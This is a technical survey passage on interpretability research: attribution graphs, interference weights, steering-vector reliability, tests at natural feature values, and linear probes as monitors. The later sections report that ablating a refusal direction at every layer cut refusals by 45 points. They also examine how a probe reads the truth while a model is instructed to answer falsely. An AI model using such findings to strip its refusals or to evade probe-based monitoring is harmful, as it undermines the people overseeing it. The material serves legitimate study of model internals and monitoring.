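Here aₛ is the activation of s. If aₛ is 3 and dₛ · eₜ is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. The activation changes from token to token, but dₛ · eₜ stays the same. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls this property edge invariance.

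In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) used transcoders to trace whole prompts through an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for all the MLP blocks. The largest version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they added back the transcoder's errors and held the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an edge.

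For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths to "basketball". One starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other starts at the name and promotes basketball. Ablating the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer's logit and affected the other path less, as expected from the graph.

Adding up the graphs from many prompts doesn't give a diagram of the whole model, partly because attention heads also carry contributions between features. The size of these contributions depends, as with the Paris feature earlier, on each head's attention shares, which change from prompt to prompt.

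The graph doesn't show where these shares come from. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a question is about a familiar person, the suppressed features are missing from the graph, although their suppression helps explain why the model answers.

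A model can also use different features on different prompts for what looks like the same task. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, and found more overlap. The graphs for 100 prompts differed in their outer parts, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

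### Virtual weights and interference

The part of an edge that doesn't depend on the prompt is called a virtual weight. In the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature can write to several later layers, so its decoder directions have to be added up first:

Vₛₜ = (sum of the decoder directions of s for the layers before t) · eₜ

Many virtual weights do nothing useful, although together they look like the global diagram researchers wanted. Three directions spaced evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5, even if the features they represent are unrelated. The residual stream has more dimensions than a plane, but it holds far more features than it has dimensions, so almost every pair of features has some virtual weight between them.

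Researchers call the unwanted connections interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly studied them in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), using a small network that had to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. Only the weight from each feature to itself was useful. They then trained a second network from another random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues write that they studied attribution graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid interference.

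### Two corpus averages

Two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them that never affects anything. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features behave on real text. The first result is the expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed:

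ERA = E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)] × Vₛₜ

E means the average over all tokens in a corpus, and 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 where t is active and 0 elsewhere. ERA is close to the average of many prompts' attribution graphs, excluding everything that passes through attention.

The second is the target-weighted form (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens where the target t is strongly active:

TWERA = (E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]) × Vₛₜ

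This invented example has 1,000 tokens. An active source always has a value of 2, and an active target always has a value of 1.

| Connection | Virtual weight | Tokens with both active | Tokens with target active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.1 | 200 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Rare target | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 4 |
| Rare source, common target | 2 | 1 | 200 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Never active together | −5 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

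ERA ranks the common connection first, although its virtual weight is small. TWERA divides by the target's average activation, which moves a connection to a rare target up the ranking. It doesn't do the same for a rare source of a common target. On the one token where that source is active, it adds 4 to the target, but it ranks below the common connection on both averages, even though the common connection adds only 0.2 each time.

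The last row could be harmless interference or a strong inhibitory connection in which an active source always switches the target off. Both averages are zero in either case. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition badly, and that it often gives a high score to a tiny virtual weight because the two features are often active together. Still, when they ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense.

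They had clearer success with a narrower set of inputs, two-digit addition problems. They kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems and looked at the virtual weights without averaging. Most connections were then interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. The resulting diagram covers all two-digit additions but describes the model only on those inputs.

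### A small model with 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters to test directly which virtual weights matter. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, four attention heads and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight. The counts below follow from these sizes.

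| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to logits, directly | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions to logits, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, directly | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions to attention scores | 104.9 million |

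There are about 331 million connection weights in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters. Together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the original model exactly. But training couldn't set them independently. For example, there are 16.8 million direct connections from tokens to logits, excluding positions, and they all come from multiplying two matrices with 2.1 million entries in total. Changing the matrices to improve one connection changes many others.

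### Effectiveness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa]

The vector a lists how much the weight contributes to each logit at a given token of text, and p lists the model's output probabilities there. Varₚ(a) is the variance of these contributions, with each possible next token weighted by its probability. If the weight adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities don't change and the variance is zero. In matrix form, the variance is aᵀFa, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. E is an average over about 537 million tokens of training text. The result approximates a KL divergence in nats, the unit of loss when computed with natural logarithms.

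For a weight w that contributes to a single logit j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

Here s is the activation of the source, which for a token is 1 where the token occurs and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a token has a weight of 3 to a word with a probability of one in a million, and a weight of 1 to a word with a probability of 0.2. Where the token occurs, the first weight has an effect of 0.0000045 nats and the second has an effect of 0.08 nats, almost 18,000 times as much. A large weight can therefore have little effect if other parts of the model make its target improbable.

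In one example, the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible endings in capitals.

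### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For a weight to a single logit j, Turner and colleagues derive the exact change at each token:

change in loss = ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, if j is the actual next token

change in loss = ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))), otherwise

For a positive weight, the second line is always negative. Because "utions" is never the right answer in the training data, the weight from "IN" to "utions" can only do harm there.

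Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Suppose s is 1, w is 2 and pⱼ is 0.3. Removing the weight raises the loss by 1.70 if token j is correct and lowers it by 0.30 if it isn't. If pⱼ is the same every time, the weight helps on average if j is correct more than 15% of the time. The weight adds 2 to the logit in every case, so whether it helps depends only on which token is correct.

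The sign is hard to determine in practice. Turner and colleagues also averaged the change in loss over separate batches of 16,384 tokens. Removing a weight typically raised the loss in some batches and lowered it in others, even when the weight was clearly helpful overall. They needed up to a billion tokens to estimate the overall averages.

Virtual weights that target features can be even harder to interpret. One feature in the model is active on line breaks in computer code and relies on attention to earlier code, such as the word "public". Negative direct weights from other whitespace tokens raise the attention input needed to activate it, so it is strongly active only on line breaks. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which alone would suggest that it tracks position. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost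 cancel, so the two groups of position weights make sense only together.

### How many connections does the model need?

In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, the least effective had almost no effect on the loss, and those in between were a mixture. For a feature for the endings of French words, the largest virtual weights led to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down the list but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones. For a Chinese-text feature, the largest virtual weights were already helpful, and sorting changed little.

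Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

They round the last figure to 0.1. The full model's loss is 3.38, and assigning equal probability to every token would give 8.32, so removing 85% of the weights loses about 1.4% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing. But the remaining 50 million weights are still 17 times the number of original parameters. When only 1% of the weights remained, the model performed much worse.

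The helpfulness measurements suggest that a better score wouldn't make the diagram much smaller. Of 7,765 randomly sampled weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. The helpful ones together contributed about 13 times as much as the harmful ones took away. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require only 2.4% of the weights, but keeping 99% would require 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together could do more or less damage than that sum. Turner and colleagues suspect that progress will depend on finding better units than tokens and transcoder features.

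### Rare contexts

Effectiveness squares each contribution, so positive and negative effects can't cancel, but a weight that matters on very few inputs still gets a low score. Suppose a weight of 1.8 affects only one of the 537 million tokens, where its target has a probability of 0.5. Its effect there is ½ × 1.8² × 0.25 = 0.405 nats, or 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ when averaged over all the tokens. The cutoff for removing 85% of the weights was 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, so this weight would be removed, and the target's probability on that input would fall from 0.5 to 0.14. If the same context had occurred twice, the weight would have been kept.

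The score also depends on what the corpus contains. The model's training text came from documents labelled as English or code, so its Chinese feature had few chances to affect the average. The same weights could rank far higher on a Chinese corpus. The rise in loss after pruning is also an average, so it could hide severe damage on a few tokens.

Averaging within groups of inputs would reveal some of these cases if the groups occur in the corpus. It can't reveal the effect of a weight between two features that are never active together in the corpus but could be on an unusual prompt. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think it's likely that alignment research can mostly ignore these weights, but they aren't fully convinced and call for serious scrutiny. The "utions"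 weight is harmful on average and useless for explaining normal predictions, but it is still part of the model and could affect its output on text unlike the training data.

### From one layer to large models

The "utions" example is good evidence that interference exists in trained language models. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a flaw in a learned dictionary can't explain it. Larger models also pass many features through a limited residual stream, so they should have interference weights too. Parameter decomposition wouldn't avoid the problem, since the parts it finds also interact through the residual stream.

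The percentages are less likely to carry over to other models. The model has no normalisation and no connections between features in different layers, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. In the toy network of Olah and colleagues, longer training made the interference weights more structured. Turner and colleagues note that some of their transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, which could make the model seem to need more connections than it does.

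Scoring every connection in a large model isn't practical either. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs, not counting connections through attention. Turner and colleagues say their two scores don't scale well to such models, and suggest developing substitutes that need less compute, like ERA and TWERA. In the small model, a version of expected attribution gave results similar to those from effectiveness.

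Some researchers read the weights of larger models anyway. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) does so for vision transformers, because a cross-layer transcoder's weights don't change with the input. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for language models. Their method, WeightLens, uses unusually large virtual weights to predict which tokens activate a feature, then runs the model on those tokens and keeps only those that activate it. This produced confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

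Many of the other features depend on context, so no list of tokens can describe them. Even a confirmed description covers only what activates a feature. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested whether changing a feature affected the output as its description implied, scores were low for every method, including those based on activations. They attribute this mainly to redundancy in the model, which makes the effect of steering a single transcoder feature small.

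## Steering experiments and tests at natural feature values

Steering with one transcoder feature can be ineffective because of redundancy, but researchers often get large effects from a direction built from many examples. Although they add the same vector on every prompt, its effect varies, and on some prompts it moves the model away from the intended behaviour.

The usual method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from questions with two possible answers, one that shows a behaviour (y⁺) and one that doesn't (y⁻). Researchers append each answer to the question x, record the residual stream h at the answer token in one layer, and average the differences over N questions:

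v = (1/N) Σ [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

To steer the model, they add λv to the residual stream at that layer, where the multiplier λ sets the strength.

### Steerability and reversed samples

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made the first systematic study of how this effect varies from one input to the next. They built vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, covering personality traits, sycophancy and risky behaviour among other things, and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Their output measure m is the logit of the matching answer minus that of the opposing one. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. Steerability is the slope of that line, which for strengths spaced evenly around zero is

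steerability = Σ λ·m(λ) / Σ λ²

Suppose m is 0.5, 1 and 2.5 on one question at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The slope is (−0.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 1. If m is 1.2, 1 and 0.6 on another question, the slope is −0.3, so steering towards the behaviour makes the matching answer less likely. The steerability of a whole dataset is a global score, the average of its questions' slopes, which is 0.35 for these two. Opposite effects cancel in this average.

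Tan and colleagues found a wide range of slopes in every dataset, including negative ones. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. The answer that matched the behaviour was A as often as B, so the letters should have cancelled out of the steering vector. Even so, some vectors worked better when the matching answer was A and others when it was B. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, steering also depended on which word matched the behaviour. These two properties explained much of the variance in some datasets and little in others. The average steerability of a dataset was similar in the two models (correlation 0.77), so unreliable steering is not specific to one of them.

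Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the share of reversed samples. A sample is reversed if steering with λ = 1 lowers m instead of raising it:

share reversed = P(m with steering − m without steering < 0)

They tested 36 of these datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat with seven training prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an answer, an instruction or five worked examples. Every format had a positive average effect, but 29 to 43% of samples moved in the opposite direction. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50%.

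A vector unrelated to the behaviour would reverse about half of the samples, so 29 to 43% is slightly better than chance. However, the share doesn't reflect the size of each change, so a drop of 0.01 in m counts as much as a drop of 3, and the model's answer may stay the same on a reversed sample.

### Two predictors of steerability

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a steering vector will work. One is how closely the activation differences for the training questions agree, which they measure with the cosine between each question's difference and the steering vector. If two questions give differences of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.71 with it. If they give (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0), the average is (0.1, 0) and the cosines are 1 and −1, so the vector points away from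 what the second question requires.

The other is how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation. Braun and colleagues project the activations onto the line through the two group means and compute

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group along the line. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4, and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is only 1. In this second case, if the groups are normally distributed, a random matching activation lies further along the line than a random opposing one 76% of the time.

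Datasets with higher agreement and better separation had larger steering effects and fewer reversed samples. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer account of this work, concludes that one straight direction is too simple an approximation of many behaviours. The correlations are consistent with that, but they come from one model and one fixed layer. They are also correlations across datasets, so they can be used to flag an unreliable vector but not to identify which questions it will fail on.

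### Larger models and written answers

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue more optimistically, in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, that a useful direction often exists but researchers miss it by using the same layer and strength for every behaviour. They searched over layers and strengths for 20 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Getting within 5% of the best score took an average of 13.7 trials, or 8.2 when they searched only the 15 layers where the training differences agreed most.

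Some concepts stayed difficult. For each one, Robertson and colleagues applied five pairs of contrasting instructions to 100 questions. They then compared the agreement between differences from the same question with the agreement between all differences:

granularity = average cosine within a question / average cosine over all pairs

If these averages are 0.6 and 0.3, the granularity is 2. Different instructions then give fairly similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (correlation −0.46) and took longer to optimise (0.44). A better search can correct a poor choice of layer, but it can't make one vector fit directions that differ between questions. The best score also covers a whole set of questions, so a high score doesn't rule out reversed samples.

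Average steering effects seem to be reproducible. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose layers and strengths for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on new questions. The average gains on the original and new questions had a rank correlation of 0.945. Side effects were harder to control. Raj picked settings that should reduce accuracy on three general benchmarks by at most 1 percentage point, but on new data only 37.5% of them both stayed within that limit and kept their effect on the behaviour. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did.

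Multiple-choice logits may also not reliably predict what a model writes. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered texts from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. A language model judged whether each text expressed the concept and still answered the prompt. Averaged over all strengths, including many that were much too weak or too strong, the success rate was between 11 and 23%, depending on the model and method. As the strength rose, the success rate increased, then fell as the texts became incoherent. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

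In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change in the logit difference at ordinary steering strengths. A multiplier of 8 changed the logit difference for nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. Other steering methods have similar problems. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods other than CAA on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement or got worse.

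### Steering that adapts to the input

If the right direction or strength depends on the prompt, a steering method can choose it separately for each prompt. To choose the strength, Fan and colleagues generate a few tokens at every candidate strength and predict from the model's internal states which strengths will work. They then write full answers at only the most promising strengths, stopping when a judge accepts one. With up to 20 full attempts per prompt, this reached about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating 11% as many tokens. The method needs a judge that can recognise a successful answer.

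*IDEEA* (2026) sorts training activations into clusters, each with its own steering direction, and uses the direction of the cluster nearest to the new prompt's activation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) steers less when an activation already points the desired way, and reduces steering or turns it off when the prompt is unlike the training examples. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected entries of the activation instead of adding a constant. Multiplying by 1.2 turns 5 into 6 and 0.5 into 0.6, while adding 1 would also turn 5 into 6 but would turn 0.5 into 1.5.

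Such methods treat the variation as a control problem and don't explain what the model does without steering. Also, a controller that changes the steering direction from prompt to prompt provides little evidence about any one fixed feature.

### Installation, removal and rescue

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) distinguish four claims that researchers often conflate. A feature is associated with a concept if it tracks that concept, and it controls a behaviour if changing the feature changes the behaviour. It is sufficient for the behaviour if its natural values, meaning those it takes on ordinary inputs, can reproduce the behaviour. The model uses the feature if its own computation depends on those values. Che and Li test sufficiency and use only with natural values, because a large steering vector may activate computations that the model doesn't normally perform.

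Each test uses a target input c₁, which shows more of the behaviour, and a matched comparison input c₀, which shows less. The feature's natural values on them are Z₁ and Z₀, and Y(c, z) is the behaviour on input c when the experimenter sets the feature to z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the two inputs:

Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal copies the comparison's value into the target input. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural contrast, averaging over all pairs before dividing:

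installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Downstream rescue starts with an edit at an earlier point in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour on the target input. The experimenter then restores the feature to its natural value while leaving the earlier edit in place:

rescue = [Y(edited, feature restored) − Y(edited)] / [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(edited)]

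Installing a feature tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Che and Li measure how much a model uses a feature by taking the larger of the removal and rescue effects, since either test can miss a feature that the model uses. Removal can miss it when other components carry the same information, and rescue can miss it when the behaviour needs several components and only one is restored.

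In their grammar example, the target input is "The nurse", the comparison input is "The nurses", and Y is the logit of a singular verb such as "is" minus that of the plural form. The candidate is a set of 147 SAE features across six layers of Pythia-70M that an earlier study had linked to verb agreement. The figures are averages over 232 such pairs, with nouns that the earlier study had not used.

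| Run | Singular minus plural logit |
|---|---|
| "The nurses", unchanged | −3.215 |
| "The nurses", singular values installed | 3.712 |
| "The nurse", unchanged | 4.104 |
| "The nurse", plural values written in | −2.855 |
| "The nurse", earlier edit | 2.893 |
| "The nurse", earlier edit, features restored | 3.955 |

The natural contrast is 4.104 + 3.215 = 7.319. Installation raises the score by 6.927 and removal lowers it by 6.959, each 0.95 of the contrast. The earlier edit lowers the score by 1.211, and restoring the features recovers 1.062 of that, so rescue is 0.88.

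The feature set passes all three tests. Random feature sets matched for size and activation frequency changed the logit difference by only 0.28 to 0.65. However, the earlier edit removed only about a sixth of the contrast, so the rescue figure applies to a small part of the behaviour. The result also applies to the 147 features as a group and doesn't establish that the model uses any one of them.

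### A feature that steers strongly but transfers little

Che and Li mainly study a published SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B, which they call the unknown-entity latent. It tends to be more active when a prompt names a film, player, city or song that is unfamiliar to the model. The behaviour they study is abstention, where the response gives no real answer and instead expresses uncertainty, declines, or questions whether the thing exists.

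The feature tracks the concept imperfectly. In random pairs of one known and one unknown entity, it is more active on the unknown one about 75% of the time. Che and Li steered the model by adding the feature's decoder direction, scaled to about twice the norm of the residual stream, from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt. On 400 questions about unknown entities, abstention rose from 33% to 79%. The effect varied by question. Of the 268 questions the model had answered before steering, 197 changed to abstentions and 71 didn't. Another 13 changed from abstention to an answer.

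The next experiment set the feature to one of two fixed values, at the entity's last token only. The lower value, 15.5, was near the top of the feature's natural range, and the higher, 117.8, was the level that the published steering reaches. The feature never exceeded 31.7 on unedited prompts from the 400 new questions.

| Feature value | Abstention | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% | |
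| 15.5 | 38.5% | +1.5 points |
| 117.8 | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The 95% interval for the effect at the natural value, −1.2 to 4.2 points, includes zero. The right comparison is the 12 points from the same one-token edit, because the 46 points from the published steering partly come from editing extra tokens.

Che and Li suggest that large edits may work through computations that natural variation never engages, but a constant effect per unit would also fit these figures. The high value is about 112 units above the median and adds 12.0 points, or 0.11 points per unit. At that rate, the natural value should add about 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 observed. The feature may have a weak effect per unit and vary too little on ordinary prompts to matter much.

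For the installation and removal tests, Che and Li matched 148 questions about unknown entities with questions about known ones. Abstention differed by 27.7 points between the two groups. Installing the unknown-entity feature's value reproduced 12% of this difference, and removing it eliminated 7%. The intervals are wide, reaching 34% for installation and 29% for removal, so the data are stronger evidence against a dominant role for the feature than against a modest one. The feature's average value differed by 4.6 units between the groups, while the published steering shifts it by about 113 units.

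A companion feature for known entities did no better at explaining factual accuracy. Over 500 pairs of prompts, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the prompt used a common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, instead of a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, so the relevant information was present at that position. Copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which indicates that this feature didn't carry the information.

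Edits within the natural range can still work, despite these weak results. Che and Li also took a direction for refusing an instruction and set it to the average value it has on prompts where the model refuses. This raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts.

### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

The SAE may have split the concept badly, so Che and Li also tested a direction that doesn't depend on the SAE, the difference between each model's average activations for known and unknown entities.

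| What they tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma-2-2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma-2-2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

In Llama, installing the direction's value nearly reproduces the abstention rate for unknown entities, but removing it changes little. In Gemma, removal has the larger effect. The interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues defined for attention heads explains how this can happen. Applied to these tests, it equals the removal effect minus the installation effect:

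Llama: 3.0 − 40.0 = −37.0 points

Gemma: 16.9 − 7.4 = +9.5 points

The redundant pair min(1, a + b) produces a negative interaction. Llama may have signals besides this direction that an entity is unknown, so adding the direction to a known entity is enough to cause abstention, but removing it from an unknown entity leaves the other signals in place. A positive interaction resembles the gate, where the direction matters mainly when something else about the prompt also favours abstention.

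This reading isn't certain. Abstention is all-or-nothing, and a threshold can create interactions by itself, as Fu and Slough's voting example illustrates. The two inputs in a pair also name different entities, so they differ in more ways than "The nurse" and "The nurses" do. Low rescue in both models could mean that later layers compensated or that the earlier edit acted through other routes.

### Writing a value into the model

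The instruction "set the feature to 15" is ambiguous because an SAE's encoder reads a feature along one direction and its decoder writes it along another. For the unknown-entity feature, adding 1 unit of the decoder direction raises the encoder's reading by only about 0.28. Raising the reading by 10 therefore takes about 35 units, but the usual decoder rule would add 10. Che and Li used the larger edit for the two entity features, so their weak results can't be explained by an edit too small for the encoder to register.

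With the 147 agreement features, they compared two rules. The decoder update adds the requested change in each feature along its decoder direction:

h′ = h + Σ (requested valueⱼ − current valueⱼ) dⱼ

The encoder-constrained update instead searches for a change to h that makes the SAE read almost exactly the requested values.

| Rule | Installation | Removal | Rescue | Right verb after installation | Average error on a pair |
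|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 229 of 232 | 0.60 logits |
| Encoder-constrained | 0.799 | 0.981 | 0.560 | 230 of 232 | 1.48 logits |

The rule that better matches the feature values is worse at reproducing the behaviour. This can happen because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the output of the SAE's encoder. Suppose the encoder computes 0.6 times the first entry of h plus 0.8 times the second. Adding either (5, 0) or (1.8, 2.4) to h raises this sum by 3. But if the next layer uses only the first entry, its input rises by 5 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

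Both rules got the verb right on nearly every pair, so the choice of verb would not have revealed the difference between them. With the decoder update, the average score after installation was 0.39 logits below the target, but individual pairs missed the target by an average of 0.60 logits, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled.

### Steering or ablation when several features carry the same information

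*Many Are My Names* argues for steering over ablation. Ablation can understate a feature's role, either because the model recovers the information from another token or because the SAE has split one representation across several features. Steering adds a signal, so the other copies can't mask its effect in the same way. Steering in both directions also shows what the feature promotes and what it suppresses.

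The study's control shows that a visible steering effect can prove little, because many random directions also produced one. For each feature, the experimenters added and subtracted twice its peak activation at every token and generated 72 texts from 12 prompts. They kept the feature if a language model found a consistent effect in at least two of six groups of texts. When they ran the same test on 50 random directions at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 passed. Some of the selected features made the model revert to its usual assistant persona, but none of the random directions did, and most of them had no distinct kind of effect, so the content of an effect is better evidence than its consistency.

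Redundancy is a good reason to test a feature by adding it, but it doesn't justify adding an unnatural amount. In the redundant pair min(1, a + b), adding a at its natural value of 1 produces the full output. Installing a feature at a natural value therefore has the advantage claimed for steering, although the combination of that value with the rest of the prompt may still be unusual. Llama's known–unknown direction illustrates this advantage, since removal alone would have suggested that the direction hardly mattered.

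Steering doesn't avoid compensation either. If later components counteract a signal in proportion to its size, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, they counteract increases as well as decreases. But Ahmad and colleagues measured this only between the values the signal takes on two matching statements, so the proportional relationship may not hold for the much larger changes in steering experiments.

Successful steering also doesn't show whether the model depends on any of the copies. Ablating them together is a better test. Che and Li found that ablating the refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The wider ablation shows that the direction matters somewhere, but it disturbs the model much more and doesn't locate the computation.

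An average effect also doesn't show which inputs depend on the feature. Setting the unknown-entity feature to 15.5 raised abstention by only 1.5 points overall, but the model stopped answering 18 questions and started answering 12 others. Some of these may have been borderline cases that any small edit would have changed. Repeating the test on the same questions with random directions of the same size would show how many.

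## Evidence on monitoring, editing and safety claims

Ablation and steering change a feature, whereas monitoring only reads it, so a feature may be useful for monitoring even if it has no effect on the output. An edit works only if it changes the output. Safety claims require even more evidence, because people rely on them for inputs that nobody has tested.

### What a probe reads and what drives the answer

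Many monitors are linear probes, which compute a score from an activation vector h with a weight vector w. An SAE splits this score into contributions from its features, a constant and a part that comes from the reconstruction error e:

w · h = Σ zⱼ(w · dⱼ) + w · b + w · e

Feature j's contribution to the probe's score can differ from its effect on the model's answer, Eⱼ(x), because the contribution depends on the probe's weights and the effect depends on the model's later layers.

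*Decodability is Not Causality* compares decodability with causal importance in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The experimenters instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly when judging factual statements. A published probe still distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then ranked 16,384 SAE features by how well each decoder direction aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature, as estimated from gradients. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

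The table shows what happened when they removed different sets of 16 features. The figures are averages over five samples of 600 statements.

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
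| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features best aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many of the model's answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain the smaller effect on answers, since the aligned features made up more than twice as much of the activation vector's length.

The result in the first row is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. The experimenters chose those features partly by how active each one was, and removing them had the largest effect on both the score and the answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe did read something that the model uses, but judging a feature by its direction alone would be a mistake. The gap was also narrower when the experimenters chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the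 rest. Removing features high in both rankings then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe ranked highly.

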